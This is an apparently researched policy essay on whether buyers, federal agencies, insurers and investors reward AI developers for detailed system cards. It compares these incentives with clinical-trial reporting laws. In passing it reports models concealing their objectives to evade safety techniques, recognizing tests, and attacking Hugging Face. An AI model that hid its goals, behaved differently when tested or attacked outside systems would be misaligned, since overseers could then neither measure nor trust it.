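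Anthropic also warned that its political dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. The warning appeared in its S-1, the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic also said customers might demand extra contractual protections. A customer with such a protection can sue if the developer breaks its promise, so the protection is worth more than a statement in a system card.

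Documentation probably matters most to buyers who can't run their own tests. A company can't lawfully collect child abuse images to test a classifier, so it depends heavily on the supplier's figures. That may be why organizations gave up on child-safety tools they couldn't evaluate, a pattern François and colleagues found. Few customers could test whether a model helps with biological weapons either, but they have less reason to ask about it, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

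### What US agencies must ask for

When federal agencies buy a large language model, they have to request the developer's acceptable use policy, its "model, system, and/or data cards", guides for users and a way for users to report bad outputs. This requirement comes from *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a December 2025 memorandum by Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office.

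Vought sets no standard for the quality of a card. He says cards often include a summary of training, known risks and safeguards, and benchmark scores, but he doesn't require any of these. An agency could accept Google DeepMind's seven-page card for Gemini 3.5 Flash as readily as Anthropic's 319 pages on Fable 5.

Agencies can ask for more, but mainly about whether a model is truthful and politically neutral. The memorandum carries out a July 2025 order by President Trump that federal AI should be both, so the extra material Vought suggests includes tests for political bias, scores for accuracy and honesty, and the standing instructions that shape a model's answers. He tells agencies to keep additional requests relevant to those two principles, which leaves little room for questions about hacking or biological weapons.

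In a footnote, Vought allows but doesn't require agencies to use the documents more broadly when they compare bids, provided they say so when they invite bids. An agency could then reward detail by awarding points for thorough safety tests, which would give a developer a direct reason to publish them or at least include them in its bid.

The rule does give developers a reason to publish some kind of card. Agencies often buy AI through resellers, and Vought notes that the information they get depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate. If the developer has published a card, the reseller can pass it on. Vought also tells agencies to make the documentation requirements material to eligibility and payment, so a developer with no card could lose business, though one with a thin card probably wouldn't.

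The rule also exempts national security systems and models that agencies obtain under free open-source licences, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

Anthropic's long cards did little to protect its business with the federal government. Nolan reports that in February 2026 Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The dispute was about military and surveillance uses of the models, and better documentation would not have resolved it.

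### What officials want before a release

Governments can also delay or stop a release, and developers will do a lot to avoid that. But officials who can test a model themselves have less need of its model card. In 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the US government early access to models, influence over who used them, or promises of quick warnings about faults.

An on-time launch is worth far more to a developer than praise for its system card. The card does little to help a model launch on time, and Anthropic's long card for Fable 5 didn't prevent the order that took the model offline.

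Giving officials private access to a model could discourage publication, because a developer that has satisfied officials may see less reason to satisfy anyone else. It could also make published cards more accurate, since officials who have tested a model can tell when its card is wrong, but only if they are willing to say so publicly or at least to the developer.

The European Union offers developers clearer benefits for signing its code of practice. The European Commission says that signing means less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance with the AI Act by other means, and the Act requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Developers get these benefits by signing the code and reporting to the AI Office, and they get no further concession for publishing a long card.

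### How better information could lower a premium

Insurers have a stronger financial reason than customers or officials to study the details, because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. Trout and colleagues set out a formula for pricing insurance on an AI agent:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin).

Severity is the cost of an incident, probability is the chance of one each time the agent acts, and exposure is how much the customer uses the agent. The system and sector terms adjust the price for how the agent works and what industry it works in. Accumulation is a charge for the risk that one fault will lead many customers to make claims at once.

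Suppose a retailer's AI agent handles 1.5 million conversations a year, and each serious mistake costs $200,000. The insurer knows little about the agent and expects between five and 25 serious mistakes a year, with an average of 15. It therefore expects to lose between $1 million and $5 million, or $3 million on average. If it adds a quarter of the width of that range in case its estimate is wrong, keeps 20 per cent of the premium as profit and makes no other adjustments, it charges ($3 million + $1 million) ÷ 0.8, or $5 million.

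Now the retailer gives the insurer detailed test results, and the insurer narrows its estimate to between 10 and 20 mistakes. The retailer is no safer and the average is still 15, but the insurer halves its charge for uncertainty, which lowers the premium by roughly $600,000, to about $4.4 million.

| What the insurer learns | Expected loss | Charge for uncertainty | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very little | $1–5 million, average $3 million | $1 million | $5 million |
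| The agent is about average | $2–4 million, average $3 million | $0.5 million | $4.4 million |
| The agent is safer than average | $1–2 million, average $1.5 million | $0.25 million | $2.2 million |
| The agent is riskier than average | $4–5 million, average $4.5 million | $0.25 million | $5.9 million |

A retailer with bad results would rather hide them, since disclosure would raise its premium by about $900,000. But an insurer can refuse to cover any retailer that won't provide its results. It has good reason to do so, because if it charges everyone $5 million, the riskiest retailers pay too little for their risk and the safest may go elsewhere, a problem called adverse selection. Hiding bad results is therefore less likely to work with an insurer than with customers who never think to ask for them.

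But the saving goes to the retailer, and the developer of the underlying model gains only if cheaper insurance wins it customers. Trout and colleagues stress that two agents built on the same model can fail in very different ways, depending on their safeguards, instructions and setting. They think benchmark scores are useful for initially sorting applicants and spotting trends, but less useful for pricing insurance for a particular agent. An underwriter would learn more from tests of the retailer's own system than from the developer's card.

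### Discounts, exclusions and specialist cover

Older kinds of insurance reward good evidence. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers' premiums have varied by up to about 40 per cent depending on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25 per cent to customers that demonstrate excellent security. In American property insurance, a rating body scores each community's fire protection on a scale that runs to 105.5 points, and a better score brings lower premiums. Because the scale is graded rather than pass-or-fail, communities have a reason to keep improving. But insurers give these discounts mainly for safer practices that they or an inspector have confirmed, and customers don't have to publish anything.

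It is harder to say whether insurers that ask for more evidence also lose less money. When ransomware surged in 2020, the gap in the share of premiums spent on claims between the best and worst 25% of cyber insurers widened from 53 to 74 percentage points. Trout and colleagues take this as a sign that careful selection of customers and security advice work. But ranking insurers by their results will always produce a gap, and some of it will be due to luck. Their better evidence is that Corvus and Beazley, which combine insurance with security services, report spending a similar share of premiums on claims to the best 25%.

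So far, insurers price very little AI risk according to how well customers document their AI. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent", meaning it came from ordinary policies whose terms don't mention AI. An insurer that hasn't asked about a customer's AI can't offer a discount for good documentation.

Some insurers are excluding AI from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording in the United States, introduced forms effective from January 2026 that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance also filed exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80 per cent of such forms. A blanket exclusion applies equally to companies with excellent records and companies with none, so it removes any insurance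 reward for detailed documentation.

Specialist insurers cover some of the excluded risks, such as false statements by a chatbot, leaked data and copyright claims. They offer limits of up to $50 million, but Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest users will need roughly 10 to 100 times as much. The policies are also expensive and often narrow.

Applicants for this kind of cover may have to disclose a good deal. An underwriter may ask:

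- whether the agent deals with customers, and whether it recommends actions or carries them out;
- who manages its risks, and what authority and experience they have;
- which tests the company ran before it put the agent to work;
- what incidents and near misses it has recorded since;
- when a person steps in, and how often they overrule the agent.

Most of these questions are about the company using the model. A developer's system card could help answer a few, especially those about known faults and safeguards, but it can't show who supervises an agent at a particular bank.

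Trout and colleagues also recommend that insurers, for now, exclude losses caused by faults in the underlying model. They cite figures showing that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supply over 80 per cent of the corporate market, so one fault could lead to claims from thousands of policyholders. An insurer with this exclusion would have less reason to care how well a developer had documented its model. It might still consult the card after an incident to help decide whether the model or the customer's software was at fault.

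Developers need insurance too, but insurers may be unable to cover the dangers that safety frameworks address. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". If nobody will sell a developer a policy, detailed safety evidence can't lower its premium. Trout and colleagues suggest that developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear power companies have done. Members would pay for one another's accidents, so each would have a strong reason to examine the others' safety evidence. Because they would also be competitors, they would probably want an independent body to read it for them.

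Several people who wrote the report, including Trout, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains one of the AI standards the report compares. They therefore have an interest in a market that rewards testing and certification. Their account of exclusions and low limits is more convincing than their forecast of cover worth billions of dollars by 2030, because it is less favorable to their employer's business.

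### How insurance can encourage secrecy

Insurers want detail before they sell a policy, but may prefer less after something goes wrong. After a break-in, a cyber insurance customer usually calls a hotline, and the insurer provides a lawyer, known as a breach coach, who brings in forensic investigators. This gets the customer expert help quickly, but it also puts a lawyer in charge of finding out what happened.

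Trout and colleagues warn that insurers and customers trying to limit their liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers. Companies then hide forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, so others can't learn from them. This has happened in cyber insurance, and they see no reason to think AI will be different. The insurer and its customer both lose if a plaintiff wins, so both have a reason to prevent a damaging report from being written.

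The same reasoning could apply to system cards. An insurer that covers a developer against lawsuits may welcome a full account for its own files but still advise the developer to keep the public version vague.

The report proposes, among other remedies, that insurers require a structured account of the causes before settling any major claim. An insurer that did this alone would risk handing evidence to the next plaintiff, so the report also calls on governments to change the rules on liability and discovery, and to make it easy to report incidents anonymously to a shared database. Anesthesiologists have benefited from a similar effort, in which researchers used insurers' malpractice claims to develop safer practices, and premiums fell.

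### What investors read

Companies going public give investors a great deal of detail about their risks because the law penalizes omissions. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's October filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's section at 69,800 words, more than four times the 15,600 in Meta's filing.

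Some of Anthropic's warnings would suit a system card. The company says its models may develop too fast for adequate safety measures. It also says they have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".

Length doesn't guarantee candour in these filings either. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic tried to sound like a normal company by playing down both the danger and its willingness to bear real costs for safety. Much of any filing is standard wording that lawyers include as protection, so readers have to search for the parts that matter.

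Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also does not show that investors will pay more for a careful developer. It tells them that the company must balance their financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against its purpose of developing AI responsibly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the filing also lists the company's position on AI safety as a risk, which might bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

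Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's estimated value on prediction markets fell by about 4 per cent on news of its third-quarter revenue. Investors evidently react to sales figures, but whether they would react to a safety report is unknown. At the start of November, the company had not yet priced its shares.

### Which audiences pay for detail

| Audience | What it mainly wants | What a detailed public card earns the developer |
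|---|---|---|
| Most corporate customers | A model that works in their own trial, on acceptable terms | Probably a place among the models they try |
| Customers that can't run their own tests | Results they can compare | Possibly a sale |
| US federal agencies | A card of any quality | Nothing extra, unless the agency scores it |
| Officials who can hold up a release | Access to the model and early warnings | Little |
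| Insurers | Evidence about the customer's own system, in private | Little so far |
| Investors | Risks that could affect the share price | Some protection against claims that it hid them |

Insurers come closest to rewarding detail itself, but they would do so by charging the developer's customers lower premiums, and they don't need the detail to be public. Federal buyers reward developers for having a document at all. The evidence on ordinary corporate customers is too thin for a firm answer, and better data on their purchases would help most.

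Late cards, such as those for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Research, create a natural experiment that Google and OpenAI could study using their daily sign-up numbers. If business sign-ups rose after the card appeared, and rose more among banks and hospitals than among small software firms, that would be good evidence that some buyers had been waiting for it. Researchers would have to allow for anything else that changed that week, such as a price cut or wider access.

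Companies' purchasing files would show more directly how buyers choose. Many large buyers score competing products on a form, so a researcher could check whether the form includes system cards and whether a better card ever changed which product won. Federal agencies, which had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, could also report in how many invitations to bid since then they offered points for documentation, and in how many they asked only whether a card existed.

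The simplest way to test insurers is to ask several of them to price the same AI agent twice, once with the developer's full card and once with a thin one. If the quotes barely differed, developers could not count on insurers to reward disclosure financially. Trout and colleagues also want insurers to report separately how many AI policies they sell, what they charge and what they pay in claims. Those figures would show whether customers with better evidence have fewer losses, which is necessary for discounts to last.

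## Whether legal deadlines work: the record of clinical trials

If buyers and insurers pay developers so little for a detailed system card, governments could require one by law. Campaigners for open medical research have long argued for laws requiring every clinical trial to be reported. They think trial sponsors (the companies, universities and hospitals responsible for the trials) will report on time only if the law punishes those who don't. The World Health Organization, in guidance quoted by the campaign group TranspariMED (2021), also recommends that laws include sanctions for failing to register a trial or report its results.

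A legal duty to publish trial results has two advantages over goodwill. It binds sponsors before anyone knows the result, when promising to publish is easy. It also binds their competitors, so a company that reports a failed trial doesn't look worse than a rival that hid one. The United States has had such a law since 2007 and the European Union has applied one since 2022, long enough to see whether sponsors obey.

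### The missing antidepressant trials

Before these laws, sponsors could see a trial's results before deciding whether to publish them. If they mostly published the successes, a pattern researchers call publication bias, doctors who relied on medical journals would think a drug worked better than it did.

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) measured publication bias for 12 antidepressants. This was possible because a company that wants to sell a drug in the United States has to give its trial data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose staff analyse them independently. The researchers obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials with 12,564 patients, searched the journals for each trial, and compared the published results with the FDA's.

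| The FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published, in line with the FDA's view | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48, or 94 per cent, appeared positive. Only 51 per cent of the full 74 were positive in the FDA's analysis. Overall, the drugs looked 32 per cent more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data. Each drug still did better than a placebo in the full data, so the bias exaggerated a real benefit.

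Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether sponsors hadn't submitted the papers or journals had rejected them. But lack of time is a poor explanation, because a failed trial takes about as long to write up as a successful one. Nobody can yet compare published results with the full record for AI models, because no outsider has a complete set of developers' test results.

### What American law requires

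Congress responded to concerns about hidden results with the FDA Amendments Act of 2007. The duty works in five steps:

1. The sponsor checks whether the law covers the trial. It covers most trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices that the FDA regulates, but exempts phase 1 trials (small, early tests of a drug) and feasibility studies of devices.
2. The sponsor registers the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public government website, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. The entry includes the primary outcome, the main thing the trial will measure.
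3. The sponsor submits summary results within 12 months of the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on that outcome.
4. The National Library of Medicine, which runs the site, checks the submission and may send it back for correction.
5. If results are missing, the FDA can send a warning called a pre-notice, then a formal notice of noncompliance. A sponsor that hasn't put things right 30 days after the formal notice faces fines of up to $10,000 a day.

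Sponsors can lawfully take longer than 12 months. A sponsor that is seeking approval for a product, or plans to, can certify this and usually gain up to two more years. Others can request an extension for good cause or, in rare cases, a waiver. Stephanie Agu and Heidi Gertner of the law firm Hogan Lovells recommend this certification to clients who expect to apply for approval soon (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*).

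The 2007 law left many details open. A regulation that took effect on 18 January 2017 settled which trials the law covers and extended the reporting duty to results for products that never reach the market. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that most of the roughly 500,000 studies on the site still fall outside the law. These include observational studies, which follow patients without assigning them a treatment.

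### How many trials meet the deadline

Early compliance was very poor. *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson et al., 2015) identified 13,327 trials that ended between January 2008 and August 2012 and that the law probably covered, then checked which had posted results by September 2013.

| Who funded the trial | Results within 12 months | Results at any time |
|---|---|---|
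| Industry | 17.0% | 41.5% |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 8.1% | 38.9% |
| Other government bodies and universities | 5.7% | 27.7% |
| All trials | 13.4% | 38.3% |

Companies did better than universities, and the table understates the difference because it includes trials that had no duty to report. From a closer look at a sample, the researchers estimated that these made up 45 per cent of the industry trials, compared with 6 per cent of NIH trials and 9 per cent of the others.

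DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) made a similar count after the new regulation, in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*. Of 4,209 trials due to report, 40.9 per cent had reported on time and 63.8 per cent had reported at all. The median delay was 424 days, 59 days over the limit. The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-government sponsors.

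Experience made an even bigger difference. The odds of reporting on time were almost 12 times as high for sponsors with many trials as for those with few. If a sponsor with few trials had a 20 per cent chance, odds 12 times as high would give one with many trials a 75 per cent chance.

The on-time rate had therefore roughly tripled. IntuitionLabs makes this comparison in an argument for automating the paperwork. Some of the improvement probably comes from clearer rules about which trials to count. DeVito and colleagues also found no further improvement after July 2018, so the regulation seems to have brought a single increase, after which the rate levelled off.

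The latest official figure is harder to interpret. The FDA (2026) announced in April that 29.6 per cent of the trials that very probably had to report had submitted no results, so about 70 per cent had submitted something, on time or late. King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that the agency didn't say what period it had examined or separate drugs from devices.

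Trials that support a successful FDA application have a much better reporting record. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* looked at drugs for psychiatric and neurological conditions approved between 2005 and 2014. Only 10 per cent of the 101 trials that predated the law's requirements had results on ClinicalTrials.gov, compared with all 41 that came under them. The comparison is partly unfair to the older trials, because the site didn't accept results until 2008. Publication in journals improved too. Of the 29 older trials without a positive result, ten were unpublished and seven were written up misleadingly. All six newer ones were published, one of them misleadingly.

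Six trials is a very small sample, and a later study is less encouraging. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the earlier comparison for newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials but only seven of the 15 negative ones, which is still much better than the three out of 36 in the earlier comparison.

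### Fines that nobody has paid

The American record is a weak test of penalties because the FDA has hardly used them. Al-Faruque found no fines in the previous five years, and UAEM, a student-led group that campaigns for access to medicines, reports that the agency has never imposed one. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* list of formal notices has eight entries, the earliest from April 2021, and its penalties column is empty. None of the dated entries is from 2025. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counts 232 pre-notices since 2013, or about 18 a year.

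The FDA became more active in 2026. On 30 March it sent messages to over 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reported in November that the most recent letters had gone to Duchesnay and Addex in October. The FDA's letter to Duchesnay referred to "potential noncompliance", the wording of a pre-notice, so the company was still at least two steps from a fine.

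Even a sponsor that calculated its risks carefully would have little to fear. If all eight formal notices had gone to sponsors of the 3,000 trials in the March mailing, each trial would have had about a 0.27 per cent chance of attracting one. A sponsor that then ignored the notice for a full year would owe about $3.65 million if the FDA charged the maximum. Its expected fine before any notices went out would therefore be less than $10,000 per trial.

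In practice, the sponsor could do better still by waiting for the notice and reporting within the 30 days, which would normally bring no penalty. Sending more notices would bring in the missing results sooner, but a sponsor could still report a year or more late without a penalty.

People disagree about whether sponsors think this way. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said in the April announcement that companies were "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results" far too often. Wicks and Clissold, who advise companies on FDA law, accept that a few may do so, but in their experience the usual causes are missed deadlines, staff turnover, confusion about who is responsible, and sponsors that no longer exist. Agu and Gertner add that researchers may not know about the duty, or may be thinking about a journal article instead.

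The lawyers have an interest in a charitable explanation, but the figures partly support it. Universities, which have no share price to protect, reported less often than companies. Forgetfulness can't explain the antidepressant trials, though, because sponsors wouldn't forget failures more than 20 times as often as successes. Some sponsors forget and others hide failures. A reminder is enough for the first group, but the second has to expect to lose something by staying silent.

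### Europe's reminders

European regulators greatly increased the reporting of trial results without fining anyone. The European Commission already required sponsors to post results on an older register within 12 months. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Half of EU clinical trials not complying with guidelines, study finds* describes a study of 7,274 trials with results due, 49.5 per cent of which had reported them. Companies had reported results for 68.1 per cent of their trials, and non-commercial sponsors for 11 per cent.

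In 2018 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) started emailing sponsors about overdue results. CenterWatch's *EU Seeing Success in Trial Transparency, but Some Nations Holding Back* reports that the share of results reported later reached 83.6 per cent, although regulators could not legally fine sponsors at the time. Campaigners were also publicly naming poor performers in those years, so the emails may not explain the whole increase. Still, this is strong evidence that reporting can improve without penalties.

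A tougher EU law, the Clinical Trials Regulation, then took effect in 2022, but compliance was poor at first. The law requires a summary of results to be posted on a new register, normally within a year of a trial's end. In *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*, Till Bruckner, the founder of TranspariMED, describes a study he led of the first 234 trials due to report. It found that 116 had reported on time and 20 late, while 98 had published no real results.

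Bruckner's *New report flags gaps in clinical trial regulations across Europe* found that national regulators in seven major EU countries could fine sponsors up to €250,000. Regulators in six countries were prompting sponsors to report old trials, with "remarkable success", but those in France, Italy, Spain and Sweden appeared to be doing little or nothing. The French figures are consistent with this. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that sponsors posted results within three years for 69 per cent of private trials that ended in France in 2021, but for only 21 per cent of public ones.

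The European Medicines Agency (EMA) responded quickly to criticism of the new register. *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (EMA, 2026), dated 2 July, lists email reminders, better guidance for sponsors and a way to track overdue results by country. By November the agency was publishing the share of results that had arrived. *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that, at the latest count, results were missing for under 10 per cent of the trials whose results were due.

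That count and the earlier 98 out of 234 probably measure different things, so the large difference between them may not all be improvement. The EMA, unlike outsiders, knows which sponsors have received extensions. Bruckner's team also read the documents, whereas regulators don't seem to check whether they contain the required results. A new dashboard built in Poland gives another rate. The reminders have probably helped, but nobody can say by how much until someone repeats the original study with the same method.

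### What gets sponsors to report

Sponsors comply best when someone can withhold something they want. Leading medical journals have refused since 2005 to publish trials that weren't registered before the first patient enrolled, as *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* recounts. In Europe, sponsors must submit a trial's details to get permission to start it. STAT's *A key European clinical trial registry lacks complete and timely results* reports that the registration data for Bruckner's 234 trials were over 99 per cent complete, while only 42 per cent had complete results. Both figures cover the same sponsors and the same register, but by the time results were due, the sponsors had finished their trials and no longer needed permission to run them.

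The successful American drug applications fit this explanation. Companies applying to sell a drug must certify that they have followed the registry rules, and they badly want the FDA's approval. The agency has less leverage over them after approval. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) found that many of the studies the FDA orders after approval were behind schedule or overdue. But *Study*, a July 2026 news report from RAPS, describes research in which sponsors had completed such studies for nearly nine in ten drugs and published most of the results. Both findings can be right if companies usually finish the studies, but late.

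Research funders could use the same kind of pressure. Since 2017, the NIH has required all the trials it funds to report results, including those exempt from the 2007 law, as *Second thoughts on the final rule* explains. It can withhold money from researchers who don't comply. But that threat works only if researchers believe it, and there is little evidence that the NIH has often carried it out.

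Public trackers have a mixed record. The University of Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science built *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* because the FDA doesn't publicly track compliance. The site names overdue American trials, ranks their sponsors and calculates the fines the government could have charged. It was already running when DeVito and colleagues found no improvement after July 2018, so publicity alone didn't do much. Publicity may do more when a regulator uses the list to decide whom to contact.

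Official warnings seem to work when sponsors get them. UAEM, which wants tougher enforcement, calls the formal notices "highly successful in yielding compliance". It also petitioned the FDA to publish its pre-notices, and the FDA (2024) discussed the request in its reply. By April 2026 a spokesperson described pre-notices as public. A critic in the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills remained very sceptical that such efforts would be enough, because voluntary compliance had repeatedly fallen short since 2017.

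The large advantage of sponsors with many trials suggests that sponsors also need someone whose job is to report results. These sponsors can employ specialists, while a doctor who runs one trial has to learn the rules from scratch. Washington University in St. Louis tells its researchers which staff member to contact immediately if the FDA writes to them (WashU, 2021). Paris's public hospitals have promised that by 2028 they will post the results of every trial they funded. These measures are sensible, but nobody has separated the effect of specialist staff from that of a sponsor's size or wealth.

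### Reports that arrive without the results

A deadline can produce a document with little in it. Bruckner's team found 47 supposed results documents on the European register that left out data on a primary outcome, the number of participants or both. In some cases the team couldn't tell whether the trial had recruited any patients. Sponsors could upload almost any PDF, because nobody checked the contents.

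ClinicalTrials.gov has a standard form and people who review it, which prevents the worst of this. Even so, *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov* found that only half the completed trials with posted results gave an estimate of the treatment's effect, or a p-value (a measure of how easily chance could explain the result), for the first primary outcome. When an entry left these out, readers could sometimes work out the effect themselves from the other numbers.

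Registry entries can also contradict the published paper. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) found at least one discrepancy in 74 per cent of the phase III trials it examined from prominent journals. Phase III trials are the large ones that usually come last before approval. Many discrepancies may be small, but a reader can find them only because sponsors have to report the same trial in two places.

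### Where AI models differ from trials

The biggest difference between trial results and system cards is when readers need them. The FDA examines a new drug's data before the company can sell it, so the first patients have some protection even if the public results come a year later. Most AI models reach the public without an equivalent approval, and the system card may be all that outsiders have. A 12-month deadline for system cards would therefore be nearly useless. OpenAI has recently averaged one documented model every eight weeks, so six more would have appeared before the first card was due. GPT-5's card could have come out as late as August 2026, about four weeks before GPT-6 Astra.

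Trials are also registered when they start, so anyone can look up one that ended 18 months ago and see that its results are missing. Specialists took about three months to notice that GPT-5.2 Pro had no separate safety results, and outsiders still don't know which tests an AI developer ran but didn't report. Registering a model when training begins would fix this, but it would also reveal the project to competitors. Registering it at launch would reveal less. Launch dates are already public, so it is easier to prove that a model card is late than that a trial report is.

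A trial sponsor has to name its main outcome in advance, such as patients' scores on a depression scale after eight weeks. If someone checks the register, the sponsor can't switch unnoticed to a measure with better results. AI developers choose many of their tests as they go along, sometimes for good reasons. OpenAI wrote a new test for Astra after its models attacked Hugging Face, and a list of tests fixed in January would not have included it. Models, unlike diseases, also learn to recognize tests. A law could require a few fixed tests and let developers add others, but someone would have to replace the fixed ones often.

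There is no standard form for system cards either. On ClinicalTrials.gov, every sponsor fills in similar tables on participants, outcomes and side effects. A form for system cards could have fields for the checkpoint, the tools the model had, the number of attempts, the score and the tester's name. These facts would have filled the gap in Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash. But the trial registers show that sponsors will leave out or fudge important fields unless somebody reads what they submit.

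Trial results are also safer to publish than the results of AI safety tests, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon might help someone make one. A law on system cards therefore has to allow more redaction than a law on trials, which gives developers more room to hide results that are merely embarrassing.

### Which lessons carry over

Lawmakers should be careful with grace periods. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days late, and OpenAI published its card for Deep Research 23 days late. Both would have met the FDA's deadline of 30 days after a formal notice, even if the notice had arrived on launch day. If the FDA's daily fine had run from launch, Google would have owed $220,000, which is too little to affect its plans. California's SB 53 sets its deadline at launch and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, so it is stricter than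 the FDA's procedure, though only on paper so far, as was true of the 2007 law.

Enforcement should be much easier for AI than for clinical trials. The FDA wrote to over 2,200 sponsors in one mailing, whereas the Free Systems index covers 28 models from nine developers. A small office could read every card, check the required fields and publish a list of what was missing.

Reminders will probably achieve less with AI developers than they did with trial sponsors in Europe. They work on sponsors that have forgotten or don't know the rules, and AI developers are more like the large drug companies, which already have specialists who know them. OpenAI decided not to publish a system card for GPT-4.1 and announced that decision. A reminder won't change the mind of a developer that has already considered its competitors and legal risks, though it might if the sender could fine the developer or delay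 its next launch.

Making the card a condition of launch would most closely match the rules that work best for trials. An official would have to confirm that the card was complete before the developer could release the model. The main drawback, which Ryan Greenblatt raised about all duties tied to a release, is that staff would rush the document to meet the date. Officials could also cause delays. A quick check that every field has an answer would limit both problems, but it wouldn't catch a weak test or a misleading summary.

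Researchers can detect omitted results only if they have the full results as well as the published ones. Turner and colleagues could expose the bias in antidepressant research because the FDA had kept its own analyses of the failed trials, and outsiders could eventually get them. The EU's AI Office now receives reports on the most capable models from developers that signed its code of practice, while the public may see only a summary. If the office let independent researchers compare the two after a few years, they could count how many unfavourable results each developer had left out.
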